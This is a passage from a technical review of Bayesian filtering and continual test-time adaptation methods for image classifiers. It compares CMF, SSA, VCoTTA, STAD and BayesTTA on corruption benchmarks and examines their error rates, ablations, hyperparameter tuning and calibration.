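In the earlier one-number example, the truth is 0 and every pseudo-observation is 1. Now a predict step adds 0.5 to the variance before every update except the first. The first update halves the variance from 1 to 0.5 and moves the mean from 0 to 0.5. The predict step then brings the variance back to 1, so the gain is one half at every update.

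| Pseudo-observations at 1 | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Distance from the truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

The added variance removes the false certainty. Without it, the true value was 3.0 standard deviations from the estimate after ten observations. The estimate itself is worse, though, at 0.999 compared with 0.91, because a filter that discounts old evidence relies more on new evidence, and here all the new evidence is wrong. For the same reason, the filter recovers faster once the pseudo-labels improve. Three correct observations at 0 bring the mean down to 0.12, compared with 0.71 without the added variance.

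The width of the posterior depends on numbers the engineer chooses. No observation appears in the equations for $v$, so the filter's uncertainty is the same whether the pseudo-labels are right or wrong. If the added variance were 0.01, the standard deviation would settle at 0.31 and the truth would end up 3.2 standard deviations away. Corrales and Ríos Insua note that unlabelled data alone cannot determine how much variance to add.

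Filtering solves the problem that Kessler and colleagues found when exact inference treats the number being estimated as fixed. In their example, observations around −1 followed by observations around +1 left the estimate near 0. The estimate from a filter with a gain of one half would be close to +1 after a handful of the later observations. The filter would also have lost the earlier estimate of −1, which is a disadvantage if the old conditions return.

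Many methods therefore add some pull towards the source value $m_0$ in the predict step:

$$m_{t|t-1}=\rho\,m_{t-1}+(1-\rho)\,m_0,\qquad v_{t|t-1}=\rho^2v_{t-1}+q .$$

With $\rho=0.9$, the mean in the example settles at 0.90 instead of 1. It would also settle at 0.90 if the true value had moved to 1 and every observation were correct.

### Early filters on network weights

A Kalman filter needs an observation of the weights, and a stream of unlabelled images doesn't supply one. *Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-Time Adaptation* (CMF; Lee and Chang, 2024) adapts the network's weights with a gradient step on an unsupervised loss, then treats the adapted weights as a noisy observation of a hidden "refined source model". The hidden model moves according to the predict step above, including the pull towards the original source weights. After the update, CMF averages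 the hidden model with the adapted weights, and the next gradient step starts from that average.

A full covariance matrix over all the weights would be far too large, so CMF uses one variance for all of them. It also sets $q+r=1$. The variance starts at zero and soon settles to a nearly constant value. With $q=0.01$ and $\rho=0.99$, for example, the gain levels off at about 9% within a few dozen updates. From then on, the filter is a moving average with a constant rate and a weak pull towards the source weights.

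On ImageNet-C images with the corruptions mixed together, CMF had an error of 67.6% with a standard ResNet-50, compared with 82.0% for the unadapted network and 85.7% for TENT. The closest competitor was ROID, which averages the adapted weights with a frozen source model and had an error of 69.5%. The small but consistent gap suggests that letting the anchor move has some value. But the filter's assumptions don't cover error accumulation very well. A Kalman filter averages out measurement errors that point in random directions, whereas wrong pseudo-labels tend to push the weights the same way for many batches, and the hidden model then follows.

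Lee and Chang (2024) continued this line of work with a second method that year. In *Stationary Latent Weight Inference for Unreliable Observations from Online Test-Time Adaptation*, they applied Bayesian filtering to the adapted weights together with the source weights.

### Steady-state adaptation

A variance that settles regardless of the data can't reflect periods when the gradients become much noisier. Lee (2025), in *Bayesian Weight Enhancement with Steady-State Adaptation for Test-time Adaptation in Dynamic Environments*, identifies this as the main weakness of existing weight-averaging methods.

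Lee first shows that such averaging is already a Bayesian update. Suppose the best weights $u$ have a Gaussian prior centred on the adapted weights $w_k$ with variance $Q$, and treat the source weights $w_0$ as an observation of $u$ with variance $R$. The posterior mean is then

$$\hat u=(1-A)\,w_k+A\,w_0,\qquad A=\frac{Q}{Q+R}.$$

A fixed averaging rate $A$ therefore implies a fixed $Q$, as if the adapted weights were equally reliable throughout the stream.

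To let the variance change, Lee models adaptation as a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that follows a trend while random noise disturbs it. Over one step of size $\Delta t$, its solution has mean $m_k-g_k\Delta t$ and variance $\sigma_k^2\Delta t^2$, where $g_k$ is the gradient and $\sigma_k$ is the size of the gradient noise. One equation with this solution is

$$du=-g\,dt+\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\sigma\,dB,$$

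where $B$ is Brownian motion, the running sum of many tiny independent random moves. The filter then predicts with a gradient step and corrects with the source weights. According to Lee's conference poster, the calculation for each weight is

$$m^+=m_k-\alpha_k g_k\Delta t,\qquad P^+=P_k+\alpha_k^2\sigma_k^2\Delta t^2,$$

$$A_k=\frac{P^+}{P^++R},\qquad m_{k+1}=m^++A_k\,(w_0-m^+),\qquad P_{k+1}=(1-A_k)\,P^+ .$$

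Here $P$ is the variance of the weight and $\alpha_k$ scales the learning rate. If $\alpha_k$ is constant, noisier gradients strengthen the pull towards the source. For example, if $R=1$ and $A$ has settled at 0.10, permanently doubling the noise raises $A$ to 0.19. Each update then erases almost twice as much of the adaptation, whether or not that adaptation is useful.

Steady-state adaptation (SSA) keeps $P$ and $A$ constant and changes the learning rate instead. The equations give a constant variance only if $\alpha_k\sigma_k$ stays constant, so twice the noise should mean half the learning rate. The rule printed on the poster is

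$$\alpha_k=\frac{\sigma_\lambda^2}{\eta^2\sigma_k^2}.$$

If $\sigma_\lambda$ and $\eta$ are constants, doubling the noise cuts both the learning rate and the variance added at each step to a quarter. This is a larger reduction than the steady-state condition requires. The values of the two constants determine whether the variance stays level, so they are worth checking when implementing SSA.

The constant pull also limits how far bad gradients can move the model. If every gradient step moves a weight by the same amount in the same wrong direction, the weight settles $(1-A)/A$ steps from its source value, which is 9 steps for $A=0.10$ and 99 for $A=0.01$.

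SSA responds to gradient noise, which collapse can reduce. In the toy classifier, the four foggy images initially pushed the shift $b$ in different directions, with a standard deviation of 0.16. After three updates, when the model called everything a truck, all four pushed towards "truck" and the standard deviation was 0.07. If $\sigma_k$ measures this scatter within a batch, a learning rate inversely proportional to it would rise by a factor of 2.5 just as the model collapsed, and by a factor of six under the squared rule. Recovery would then depend entirely on the pull towards the source.

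Lee reports that SSA consistently improved the strongest existing methods across several scenarios, datasets and network architectures. A follow-up paper, *Parameter Dynamics of Online Machine Learning and Test-time Adaptation* (Lee, 2025), reports that when adaptation was stable and accurate, the log-variance of the weight changes closely matched an inverse-gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers. The resulting algorithm, SIGMA, regulates the updates to preserve this match. Lee again reports consistent gains, which matter because the match could accompany good adaptation without causing it.

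### A common framework for updates without labels

Corrales and Ríos Insua's framework, published in June 2026, divides a TTA method into five choices, none of which requires labels from the stream: the posterior from source training, the starting distribution of the adaptable weights, how the model predicts, the loss used in place of the likelihood, and the transition model.

They offer several transition models. A random walk makes no assumption about the direction of change. Mean reversion pulls the weights towards the source, as described above. Discounting divides the previous covariance by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which removes a fixed share of the old evidence. (The printed formula for the added covariance has a factor of $(\delta-1)/\delta$, which is negative and should be $(1-\delta)/\delta$.) With $\delta=0.5$, discounting gives the same figures as the table above. VCoTTA's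 prior discounts the old posterior in the same way but replaces the removed share with the source distribution, which is why its mean stopped at 0.67 in the same example.

For a batch with average loss $\ell_t$, gradient $g_t$ and curvature $H_t$, the update is

$$\Sigma_t^{-1}=\Sigma_{t|t-1}^{-1}+\beta_tH_t,\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t|t-1}-\beta_t\Sigma_t\,g_t .$$

This is a gradient step in which the covariance $\Sigma_t$ acts as the learning rate, so uncertain weights move further. Familiar methods are special cases that keep only the mean after each update and drop the covariance. TENT uses the entropy as its loss, with a constant $\beta$ and no pull towards the source. CoTTA's random restoration acts as mean reversion. With a restoration probability of 0.01, its average effect on a weight is the same as mean reversion with $\rho=0.99$, although restoration resets a few weights completely while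 mean reversion moves all of them slightly. EATA similarly anchors the weights by penalizing changes to those that mattered to the source model.

When the loss is the entropy, its curvature can be negative. In a two-class problem, this happens whenever the leading class has a probability below about 82%. Negative curvature in the update formula widens the posterior, which is sensible for ambiguous images. But to avoid numerical trouble, Corrales and Ríos Insua replace $H_t$ with the variance of the gradients across the batch, which can't be negative. For the four foggy images in the toy example, the average curvature is −0.09 and the replacement is +0.03, so the model becomes more certain about $b$ when the exact calculation would make it less certain. Corrales and Ríos Insua report that uncertainty shrinks in three small two-dimensional problems, but some of that shrinkage would occur even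 if the implied labels were wrong.

They also suggest lowering $\beta$ for uncertain images by multiplying it by $1-H/\log C$, where $H$ is the prediction's entropy and $C$ is the number of classes. In the toy example, this almost removes the misread car from the first update, because a 60% prediction gets a weight of 0.03. After three updates, the model's confidence in that mistake had reached 84%, which would get a weight of 0.36. The weighting therefore gives some protection early on, but much less once the model has become confident in a mistake.

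The covariance carried forward can improve the predicted probabilities. The framework includes an approximation that takes little compute and shrinks each score according to its variance. In the earlier example of an uncertain score, this approximation gives 78%, whereas VCoTTA's mean weights gave 88%. It helps only if the variance is realistic, which again depends on the transition model.

The framework's only test on a neural network provides little evidence about filtering. Adapting the normalization layers on CIFAR10-C gave an average accuracy of 82%, compared with 80% for TENT and 56% for the source model. The network adapted to each of the 15 corruptions separately, so errors could not carry over from one to the next. This version of the framework also discarded the covariance from earlier steps and used a different loss from TENT, and the loss alone may explain the two-point gain over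 TENT.

### Full-covariance smoothing

Most of these methods ignore correlations between weights or between neurons. *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (Wright, Jing et al., 2026) keeps these correlations by treating the layers of a BNN like successive time steps in a Kalman filter. A forward pass sends a mean and a full covariance matrix through the layers. The network then compares its prediction with a target, and a backward pass distributes the correction over the weights of each layer. The method needs to process each example only once and does not use gradient descent.

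This method needs a target for every example. In its tests, the targets were true labels, the next state of a simulated system, or demonstrations for a robot. Replacing them with the network's own predictions would bring back the double counting, and the uncertainty about the weights would shrink without any new evidence.

With real targets, the method adapted well to abrupt, unannounced changes. In one test, a small network averaged 92.2% accuracy at classifying points from two crescent-shaped classes while the pattern rotated at random every 500 examples. In another, a small add-on network corrected the actions of a simulated robot arm whose control axes turned by 18 degrees every 60 examples. The robot succeeded in 79.8% of its tasks, compared with about 63% for two earlier smoothing methods with diagonal covariances and 49.4% for ordinary training with replay.

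The extra covariance did not always give better probabilities. In an experiment on learning the motion of a simulated pole on a cart, full-covariance smoothing had a smaller prediction error than the best diagonal method (0.082 against 0.117) but a worse NLL (−4.79 against −5.71). It also requires a lot of computation, which grows as $n^2m^3$ for a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, so doubling both multiplies it by 32. Wright and colleagues also acknowledge that their recursion assumes a fixed target and has no principled model of drift. The optional noise in their algorithm adds uncertainty to the layers' outputs, whereas a filter for changing weights would add it to the weights themselves.

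### Tracking the classes and freezing the network

Another way to limit the damage is to freeze most of the network and track how its classes look. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features $z$, before choosing a class. Suppose that the features of class $k$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and that the class has frequency $\pi_k$. The probability of an unlabelled image's features is then

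$$p(z)=\sum_k\pi_k\,\mathcal N(z\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

Because this model describes the inputs, an unlabelled image is real evidence about the class means. The sum covers every possible label, so Bayesian inference does not require picking one and treating it as observed. Corrales and Ríos Insua note that the stand-in likelihood is then a proper likelihood. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the Gaussian assumption holds, and practical algorithms still use their current estimates to assign each image to classes.

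STAD, which Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick introduced in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024), combines this idea with filtering. It freezes the feature extractor and, without using labels, tracks a moving prototype for each class in the last layer. A wrong prediction therefore can't alter the features of later images, and clear images have the same features after the fog as before it. A class's prototype can still move toward images from other classes.

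The prototypes can track a shift in the features if they keep pace with it, but an abrupt switch between corruptions breaks that condition. Suppose two classes have one-dimensional features with variance 1 and means 0 and 4, and fog shifts both clusters to the right. After a shift of 0.5, a typical image of the first class gets less than a 1% probability for the second class, so the prototypes can follow the shift. If the fog arrives at once and shifts the clusters by 2.5, that probability rises to 88%. The second prototype then receives images from both clusters, and the first receives very few.

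DOTA uses a similar model for CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a truck". DOTA estimates the class distributions from the stream but, according to *BayesTTA*, assumes the same covariance for all classes. This makes the boundaries between classes linear, which is wrong if some classes are much more varied than others. If the first class above had a standard deviation of 1 and the second had 3, a feature at −4 would more likely belong to the second class, even though the first class's mean is much closer. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also models the features of each class explicitly and uses no gradient steps, so errors cannot reach the image encoder, though they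 can still distort the class statistics.

*BayesTTA* drops the assumption of equal covariances and uses a statistical test to choose between one covariance matrix shared by all classes and a separate one for each. It updates the Gaussians as images arrive, without storing the images, and calculates class probabilities with Bayes' rule. It assumes that the average KL divergence between consecutive distributions is limited, which suits the gradual changes it was designed for, such as shifting daylight.

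*BayesTTA* goes further than DOTA by retraining part of the network. It combines the Gaussian predictions with CLIP's original text-based predictions into pseudo-labels, and uses them to adjust the normalization layers of the image encoder. Pseudo-labels based on long-run class statistics are probably more stable than those from a single confident prediction, and the text descriptions add information that the stream does not alter. But a wrong pseudo-label can now change the features of later images, which brings back the original feedback loop. The stored Gaussians also describe features from earlier versions of the encoder, so they may no longer fit the features it now produces.

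*Bayesian Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analyses CLIP's predictions with Bayes' theorem and introduces Bayesian Class Adaptation (BCA), which updates the class prior from the model's posterior probabilities for the images it has seen. If trucks become more common, their prior probability rises, which helps the model classify ambiguous images. The update doesn't train the image encoder, so it avoids the loop through the network's weights, but it can create another loop because the class prior both affects the model's predictions and is updated from them.

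The toy classifier can isolate this part of the method. All the scores stay fixed at their values before adaptation. The class prior starts at 50% trucks, and after each foggy batch it is replaced with the average predicted probability of "truck". Because fog makes car C look like a truck, the prior rises to 62%, then 71%, then 77%. After this third update, the model also gives car D a 55% probability of being a truck, so it again calls everything a truck. No weight in the network has changed, so resetting the class prior to 50% restores the original predictions at once.

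## Accuracy on corruption benchmarks

The toy classifier collapsed after three updates. TENT takes longer to collapse on real images, but its decline is clear in Brahma and Rai's CIFAR100-C results. The table gives error rates at five points of the standard stream for TENT, the frozen source model, and a control that re-estimates the normalization statistics but trains no weights.

| Position in stream | Corruption | Frozen model | Statistics only | TENT |
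|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 42.1% | 37.2% |
| 4 | Defocus blur | 29.3% | 27.6% | 37.9% |
| 8 | Snow | 39.5% | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| 11 | Brightness | 29.5% | 26.5% | 70.4% |
| 15 | JPEG compression | 41.2% | 41.2% | 90.4% |

Differences in difficulty between corruptions don't explain TENT's rising error, because it also rises relative to the control's. TENT's error starts 4.9 percentage points below the control's and is still slightly lower on the third corruption. It is then 10 points higher on defocus blur, 24 on snow and 49 on JPEG compression. Even on brightness, the control's easiest corruption, TENT misclassifies 70% of images. Its final error is not far from the 99% expected from random guessing among 100 classes.

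The mean over a stream can hide such a decline. When Brahma and Rai trained the normalization layers on hard pseudo-labels instead of entropy, the mean error was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% for the frozen model. But the adapting model's error started 35 points below the frozen model's and finished 23 points above it.

### What a reset recovers

Error accumulation is milder on CIFAR10-C. Brahma and Rai report that TENT has a mean error of 20.7% when it runs without interruption and 18.6% when it resets to the source weights at each new corruption. Both versions process the same images with the same update, so the difference comes from what the uninterrupted version carries over from earlier corruptions.

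After adapting to Gaussian noise, the uninterrupted version at first does better than the reset version, by 2.9 points on shot noise and then 4.4 points on impulse noise, so a reset discards useful adaptation when the next corruption resembles the last one. From defocus blur onwards, the uninterrupted version does worse on every corruption except glass blur, and is about 8 points worse on contrast. The statistics-only control had 20.4% error, so TENT's uninterrupted training of the weights gave no benefit over the whole stream.

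Wrong pseudo-labels may not be the only cause of the decline in accuracy. In an experiment from *Universal Test Time Adaptation* (2024), a ResNet-50 adapted to 40,000 images with a single ImageNet-C corruption and then classified the remaining 10,000 images under every corruption. After training on some corruptions, error on the others rose even when the training used true labels. A network can thus lose accuracy by specializing in the current conditions. Comparing TENT with and without resets can't separate this loss from error accumulation, because a reset undoes both. Training on the same stream with true labels would show how much of the decline remains without label errors.

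TENT's performance doesn't always decline over the stream. Lyu and colleagues, who introduced VCoTTA, write that it drops in the later part, but their ImageNet-C figures don't show this. On the last corruption, TENT has 59.3% error and the statistics-only control has 67.0%. Good results on one set of corruptions don't guarantee that TENT will be safe on another, however. Brahma and Rai tested it with a standard ResNet-50 on two benchmarks, averaging the error over ten random orders of the corruptions. On ImageNet-C, TENT's mean error was 66.5%, compared with 82.4% for the frozen network. On ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 corruptions that take the geometry of each scene into account, it was 95.9%, compared with 69.2% for the frozen network.

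### VCoTTA and its rivals

Lyu and colleagues published the following comparison in 2024, using the standard stream at severity 5 and the same three network architectures as Brahma and Rai. Two of the competing methods are new to this report. SATA trains the normalization layers and uses the source model as an anchor, while SWA refines the pseudo-labels according to the short-term and long-term effects of their errors.

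| Method | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5% | 46.4% | 83.0% |
| Statistics only | 20.4% | 35.4% | 72.0% |
| TENT | 20.1% | 60.9% | 67.5% |
| CoTTA | 16.3% | 32.5% | 66.7% |
| PETAL | 16.2% | 31.5% | 67.1% |
| SATA | 16.1% | 30.3% | – |
| SWA | 15.3% | 30.0% | – |
| VCoTTA | 13.1% | 28.4% | 64.2% |

VCoTTA has the lowest mean error on all three sets. It leads CoTTA by 3.2, 4.1 and 2.5 points, which is large compared with PETAL's lead. Brahma and Rai found a standard deviation of 0.04 points over five runs of PETAL on the CIFAR sets, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain VCoTTA's lead there.

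On CIFAR10-C, VCoTTA's lead over CoTTA shrinks from 6.4 points on the first corruption to 3.2 on the last. On ImageNet-C, VCoTTA begins 5.6 points ahead and finishes 2.7 points behind, and there is no clear trend on CIFAR100-C. If VCoTTA's prior mainly prevented errors from accumulating, its lead should grow along the stream. Lyu and colleagues also noticed that the advantage was greatest early on, and suggest that the order of the corruptions may be responsible, which is possible because some corruptions may suit VCoTTA better than others. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that VCoTTA starts from a better network or adapts to the first corruption faster. This would also fit its large lead on that corruption, when few errors have had time to build up.

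### Gradual changes and other orders

Most images in the gradual test, where severity rises and falls within each corruption, are easier than those in the standard stream. The frozen model's error on CIFAR10-C drops from 43.5% to 23.9%, but TENT's rises from 20.1% to 39.1% despite the smaller changes between batches. This is probably because the stream is longer. Each corruption passes through nine severity steps, so TENT makes nine times as many updates if every step uses the full set of images.

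VCoTTA had the lowest error here too, with 8.9% on CIFAR10-C, 24.4% on CIFAR100-C and 39.9% on ImageNet-C. CoTTA's errors were 10.6%, 26.3% and 42.1%. PETAL was close to CoTTA on the two CIFAR sets, at 10.5% and 27.1%, but had 60.5% error on ImageNet-C. That figure is hard to believe, because PETAL differs from CoTTA only in its source penalty and its choice of weights to restore, and the two were within half a point of each other on the standard ImageNet-C stream. The frozen model's 81.7% error on the gradual ImageNet-C stream is also suspicious, because it is barely below the 83.0% at constant severity 5 even though most of the images are much less corrupted.

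Baseline results also differ between papers. On the gradual CIFAR10-C stream, Brahma and Rai measured 29.5% error for TENT, almost ten points less than Lyu and colleagues did. Brahma and Rai averaged over ten random orders of the corruptions, which may account for part of the difference. The two papers agree much more closely on the student-teacher methods, for which Brahma and Rai measured 10.4% error with CoTTA and 10.1% with PETAL.

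Lyu and colleagues then ran the severity-5 streams in ten random orders. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the error across orders, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 17.3 ± 0.3 | 32.2 ± 0.3 | 63.4 ± 3.0 |
| PETAL | 16.0 ± 0.1 | 33.8 ± 0.3 | 62.7 ± 2.6 |
| VCoTTA | 13.1 ± 0.1 | 28.2 ± 0.2 | 62.8 ± 1.1 |

On ImageNet-C, VCoTTA beat PETAL by 2.9 points in the standard corruption order, but the two are level over ten orders. PETAL's error in the standard order is 4.4 points above its average. Nearly every paper in the field uses only that order, so a method that does well in it can look better than it is in general.

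On ImageNet-C, VCoTTA's mean error varies less across corruption orders than that of PETAL or CoTTA, which is better evidence for its prior than the headline error rates. When early mistakes damage a model, its mean error should depend on which corruptions come first, and VCoTTA's varies less than half as much as either of the others. A small spread alone would be weak evidence, since the frozen model has the same mean error in every order. But VCoTTA's average error is also as low as PETAL's, so its stability doesn't come from a failure to adapt.

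PETAL's error on CIFAR100-C was 31.5% in the standard order but averaged 33.8% over the ten orders, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard-order result is more than seven standard deviations below the average, so it seems likely that the two tests used different settings for PETAL. If so, VCoTTA's 5.6-point lead over PETAL is overstated.

### Which part of VCoTTA brings the gain

The next table shows the ablations by Lyu and colleagues, with CoTTA's results for comparison. The last four rows differ in how the prior combines the source and the teacher, and presumably all include the warm-up and the symmetric loss.

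| Version | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 16.3% | 32.5% | 66.7% |
| No warm-up, ordinary cross-entropy | 18.4% | 31.5% | 68.1% |
| No warm-up, symmetric cross-entropy | 17.1% | 31.2% | 68.3% |
| Warm-up, ordinary cross-entropy | 13.9% | 28.8% | 64.2% |
| Source prior only | 17.4% | 35.0% | 69.9% |
| Teacher prior only | 16.3% | 33.7% | 71.2% |
| Equal weights | 14.7% | 31.3% | 67.0% |
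| Adaptive weights (full method) | 13.1% | 28.4% | 64.7% |

Without the warm-up and the symmetric loss, VCoTTA does worse than CoTTA on CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C. Warm-up lowers the error by 2.7 to 4.5 points, which on two of the three datasets is more than VCoTTA's lead over CoTTA. Once the warm-up is in place, the symmetric loss changes the error by about a point at most.

The first version of the VCoTTA paper has no control that separates the effect of the weight distribution from that of the extra labelled training. One such control would start CoTTA from an ordinary network given the same extra training. If its error on CIFAR10-C fell from 16.3% to about 13%, the gain would not be due to the uncertainty. A second control would keep the means from the warm-up but give every weight the same standard deviation, to test whether it matters which weights the source data determined precisely.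 A check that takes even less compute would be to report the warmed-up network's error before any adaptation.

The rows for the prior give a hint about that last number, because VCoTTA normally uses the same weights for its output. If the weights in the "source prior only" row also applied to the output, the teacher did not affect the output, and the row shows the warmed-up source network alone. Its errors are 3.0, 0.4 and 2.1 points lower than those of the statistics-only control, which would fit a slightly better network with re-estimated normalization statistics. If the weights instead applied only to the prior used in training, the row shows that a fixed prior restricts adaptation too much. Lyu and colleagues don't say which they did.

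Extra training cannot fully explain the improvement, however. With the teacher alone as the prior, VCoTTA still benefits from the warm-up but is no better than CoTTA on any of the three datasets. Adding the source model to the prior and choosing the weights adaptively lowers the error by 3.2, 5.3 and 6.5 points. This is good evidence that combining source and teacher helps, although the gain could come from averaging their predictions rather than from a better prior. Varying the weights in the prior while holding those in the output constant would distinguish between these explanations.

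The altered copies of each image contribute less. VCoTTA's error on CIFAR10-C was 14.9% without any copies, 13.8% with four and 13.1% with 32, and using 64 didn't lower it further. Even without copies, the error was below CoTTA's 16.3%, so the rule for selecting confident copies can't be the main reason for VCoTTA's advantage. An engineer with little computing power could use four copies, which raises the error by 0.7 points compared with 32.

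In PETAL's ablation on CIFAR100-C, CoTTA had 32.5% error. Adding PETAL's penalty for leaving the source weights lowered it to 31.6%, and choosing which weights to restore lowered it only to 31.5%. In both Bayesian methods, the source model's influence seems to matter more than the finer details of the update, and the error rates don't show that either method needs a distribution over the weights.

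### Tuning on the test labels

Researchers may use the test stream's labels to pick the learning rate, confidence margin or restoration rate that gives the lowest error, but a deployed model has no such labels. *Realistic Test Time Adaptation* (2025), a study of vision-language models, points out that tuning settings separately for each scenario goes against the purpose of TTA. Its examples are TDA, which relies on dataset-specific settings with no clear guidance for a new dataset, and DMN, which uses true labels to search for the best balance between its two sources of predictions. For a fair comparison, the study kept the settings tuned for ImageNet in all its experiments.

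Tuning can make one method look better than another that is equally good. Suppose two methods perform equally well on average, and changing the settings of either one shifts its error on a given stream up or down at random, with a standard deviation of one point. If researchers try 20 settings for their own method and only one for the rival, the best of the 20 will beat the rival by about 1.9 points on average. On a new stream, that setting would do no better on average than the others. For comparison, VCoTTA leads SWA by 2.2 points on CIFAR10-C and 1.6 on CIFAR100-C.

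The effect is probably smaller than that for the margin in VCoTTA, at least on CIFAR10-C, where its value hardly mattered. The ImageNet-C result is less secure, because the 64.2% in the main comparison matches the version with ordinary cross-entropy, whereas the full method with the symmetric loss had 64.7%. Choosing the loss for each dataset required labels. The difference is only half a point, and VCoTTA would still be ahead of CoTTA, but the main comparison does not test one fixed method on three datasets.

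Giving every method identical settings, as Lyu and colleagues report doing, doesn't solve the problem. A learning rate that suits a student-teacher method with a strong pull towards the source can be much too high for TENT, which has no such pull. TENT's 60.9% error on CIFAR100-C is therefore a result for one choice of settings. Slower updates might well have delayed the collapse or prevented it within 750 updates, but they would also have made TENT less useful on the first corruptions.

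*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) compared 13 methods on five datasets, using the same batch size and hyperparameter search procedure for each, so that no method benefits from extra tuning by its inventors. But if the search uses test labels, all the error rates are lower than an engineer could expect in practice, and the methods most sensitive to their hyperparameters gain the most. A stricter test would choose the hyperparameters on one group of corruptions and report the error on another. For CTTA, it would also need to change the order of the corruptions, since hyperparameters can suit a particular sequence as well as particular images.

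### Comparisons with newer methods

These tables compare VCoTTA only with methods from 2023 or earlier, so its lead in 2024 doesn't make it the best method in 2026. The survey by Maharana and colleagues describes rapid growth in the field since CoTTA appeared, and sorts the methods into three families according to what they optimize, which parameters they change and how they build the network. None of the families is specifically Bayesian. *Maintaining Consistent Inter Class Topology in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2025) introduces a method that is designed to keep the distances between class centres stable while the features change, and that corrects for class imbalance within batches. Stabilizing these distances addresses the merging of classes during collapse more directly than a prior on individual weights does.

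Published error rates are a poor basis for ranking these methods because the test conditions differ too much. In the 2026 experiments of Liu and colleagues, the frozen network had 69.4% error on ImageNet-C, far below the 83.0% of the frozen ResNet-50 used with VCoTTA, so a newer method could have a lower published error than VCoTTA without adapting any better. Results differ slightly even when the set-up is nominally the same. A frozen ResNet-50 had a mean error of 82.35% on ImageNet-C in Brahma and Rai's tests and 83.0% in those of Lyu and colleagues, although neither the order of the corruptions nor the adaptation settings can affect a frozen network. This difference is larger than PETAL's lead of about half a point over CoTTA in Brahma and Rai's ten-order test.

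Unlike TENT and CoTTA, VCoTTA and PETAL need source data before deployment. Maharana and colleagues note that some methods also use a small amount of source data to guide adaptation. A fair comparison would either give every method the same labelled images before deployment or report separate results for methods that need them.

Part of the field has also moved to vision-language models. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 15 TTA methods for these models on 15 datasets. Seven of the methods learn from the stream, and the other eight are episodic, treating each input separately. The benchmark measures calibration, robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as well as accuracy. Vision-language models also use knowledge learned from text, so their error rates are little help in predicting how VCoTTA would rank among newer methods on a ResNet-50.

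Using the same architecture is not enough to make error rates from different tests comparable. CMF, Lee and Chang's filtering method, has an error of 67.6%, compared with 64.2% for VCoTTA. But CMF's test used a stream of mixed corruptions on which TENT's error was 18 points higher than in VCoTTA's tests, so CMF may well be the better method.

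## Whether the stated probabilities can be trusted

A vehicle can slow down or hand control to a person when its classifier assigns a label only 55% probability, but it has no reason to do so when the classifier assigns 99% to a wrong label. Two classifiers with the same error rate can therefore cause very different amounts of harm. In CTTA the stated probabilities are also training targets, and Maharana and colleagues attribute error accumulation to pseudo-labels that become noisier and less well calibrated along the stream.

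Suppose that two models each classify two images, one truck and one car, and both models get only the first image right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the correct answer | 90% | 99% |
| Confidence in the wrong answer | 60% | 99% |
| Error rate | 50% | 50% |
| NLL | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.98 |

A person who reviews every prediction below 80% confidence will catch A's mistake and miss B's. Answering 50% every time would score 0.69 and 0.50, so B's probabilities are worse than uninformative ones.

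TENT shows the same pattern on real benchmarks. In the CIFAR10-C tests by Lyu and colleagues, it had almost the same error rate as the control that only re-estimates normalization statistics, but nearly twice the NLL.

### Scores on the standard stream

The next table gives the NLL and Brier score for each method in those tests, at severity 5.

| Method | CIFAR10-C NLL | CIFAR10-C Brier | CIFAR100-C NLL | CIFAR100-C Brier | ImageNet-C NLL | ImageNet-C Brier |
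|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 3.057 | 0.748 | 2.493 | 0.671 | 5.070 | 0.946 |
| Statistics only | 0.999 | 0.335 | 1.393 | 0.474 | 3.997 | 0.835 |
| TENT | 1.939 | 0.371 | 7.110 | 1.084 | 3.690 | 0.828 |
| CoTTA | 0.719 | 0.276 | 1.291 | 0.443 | 3.624 | 0.797 |
| PETAL | 0.590 | 0.246 | 1.227 | 0.433 | 3.639 | 0.802 |
| VCoTTA | 0.542 | 0.213 | 1.229 | 0.431 | 3.447 | 0.809 |

VCoTTA has a clear lead on CIFAR10-C, but its lower error rate could account for the whole difference between its Brier score and CoTTA's. An image's Brier score falls by 2 when a fully confident wrong answer becomes a fully confident correct one. VCoTTA's error rate is 3.2 percentage points lower than CoTTA's, which could lower the average Brier score by up to 0.064, and the actual difference is 0.063.

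VCoTTA and PETAL score about the same on CIFAR100-C. Brahma and Rai measured an NLL of 1.221 for PETAL there, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over five runs. The gap between the two papers' figures for PETAL is larger than the gap between VCoTTA and PETAL in the table.

The ImageNet-C scores are harder to interpret because VCoTTA has the best NLL and the lowest error rate, but CoTTA and PETAL have better Brier scores. The two measures can give different rankings because they weight changes in probability differently. Raising the true class's probability from 0.1% to 1% on a misclassified image lowers the NLL by 2.3 and the Brier score by only about 0.02. Lowering the confidence in a correct answer from 80% to 70% raises the NLL by 0.13 and the Brier score by 0.05. A method that makes both changes on equal numbers of images improves its NLL but worsens its Brier score. VCoTTA may do this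 because its output averages the teacher with the much weaker source model, but confirming that would require the individual predictions.

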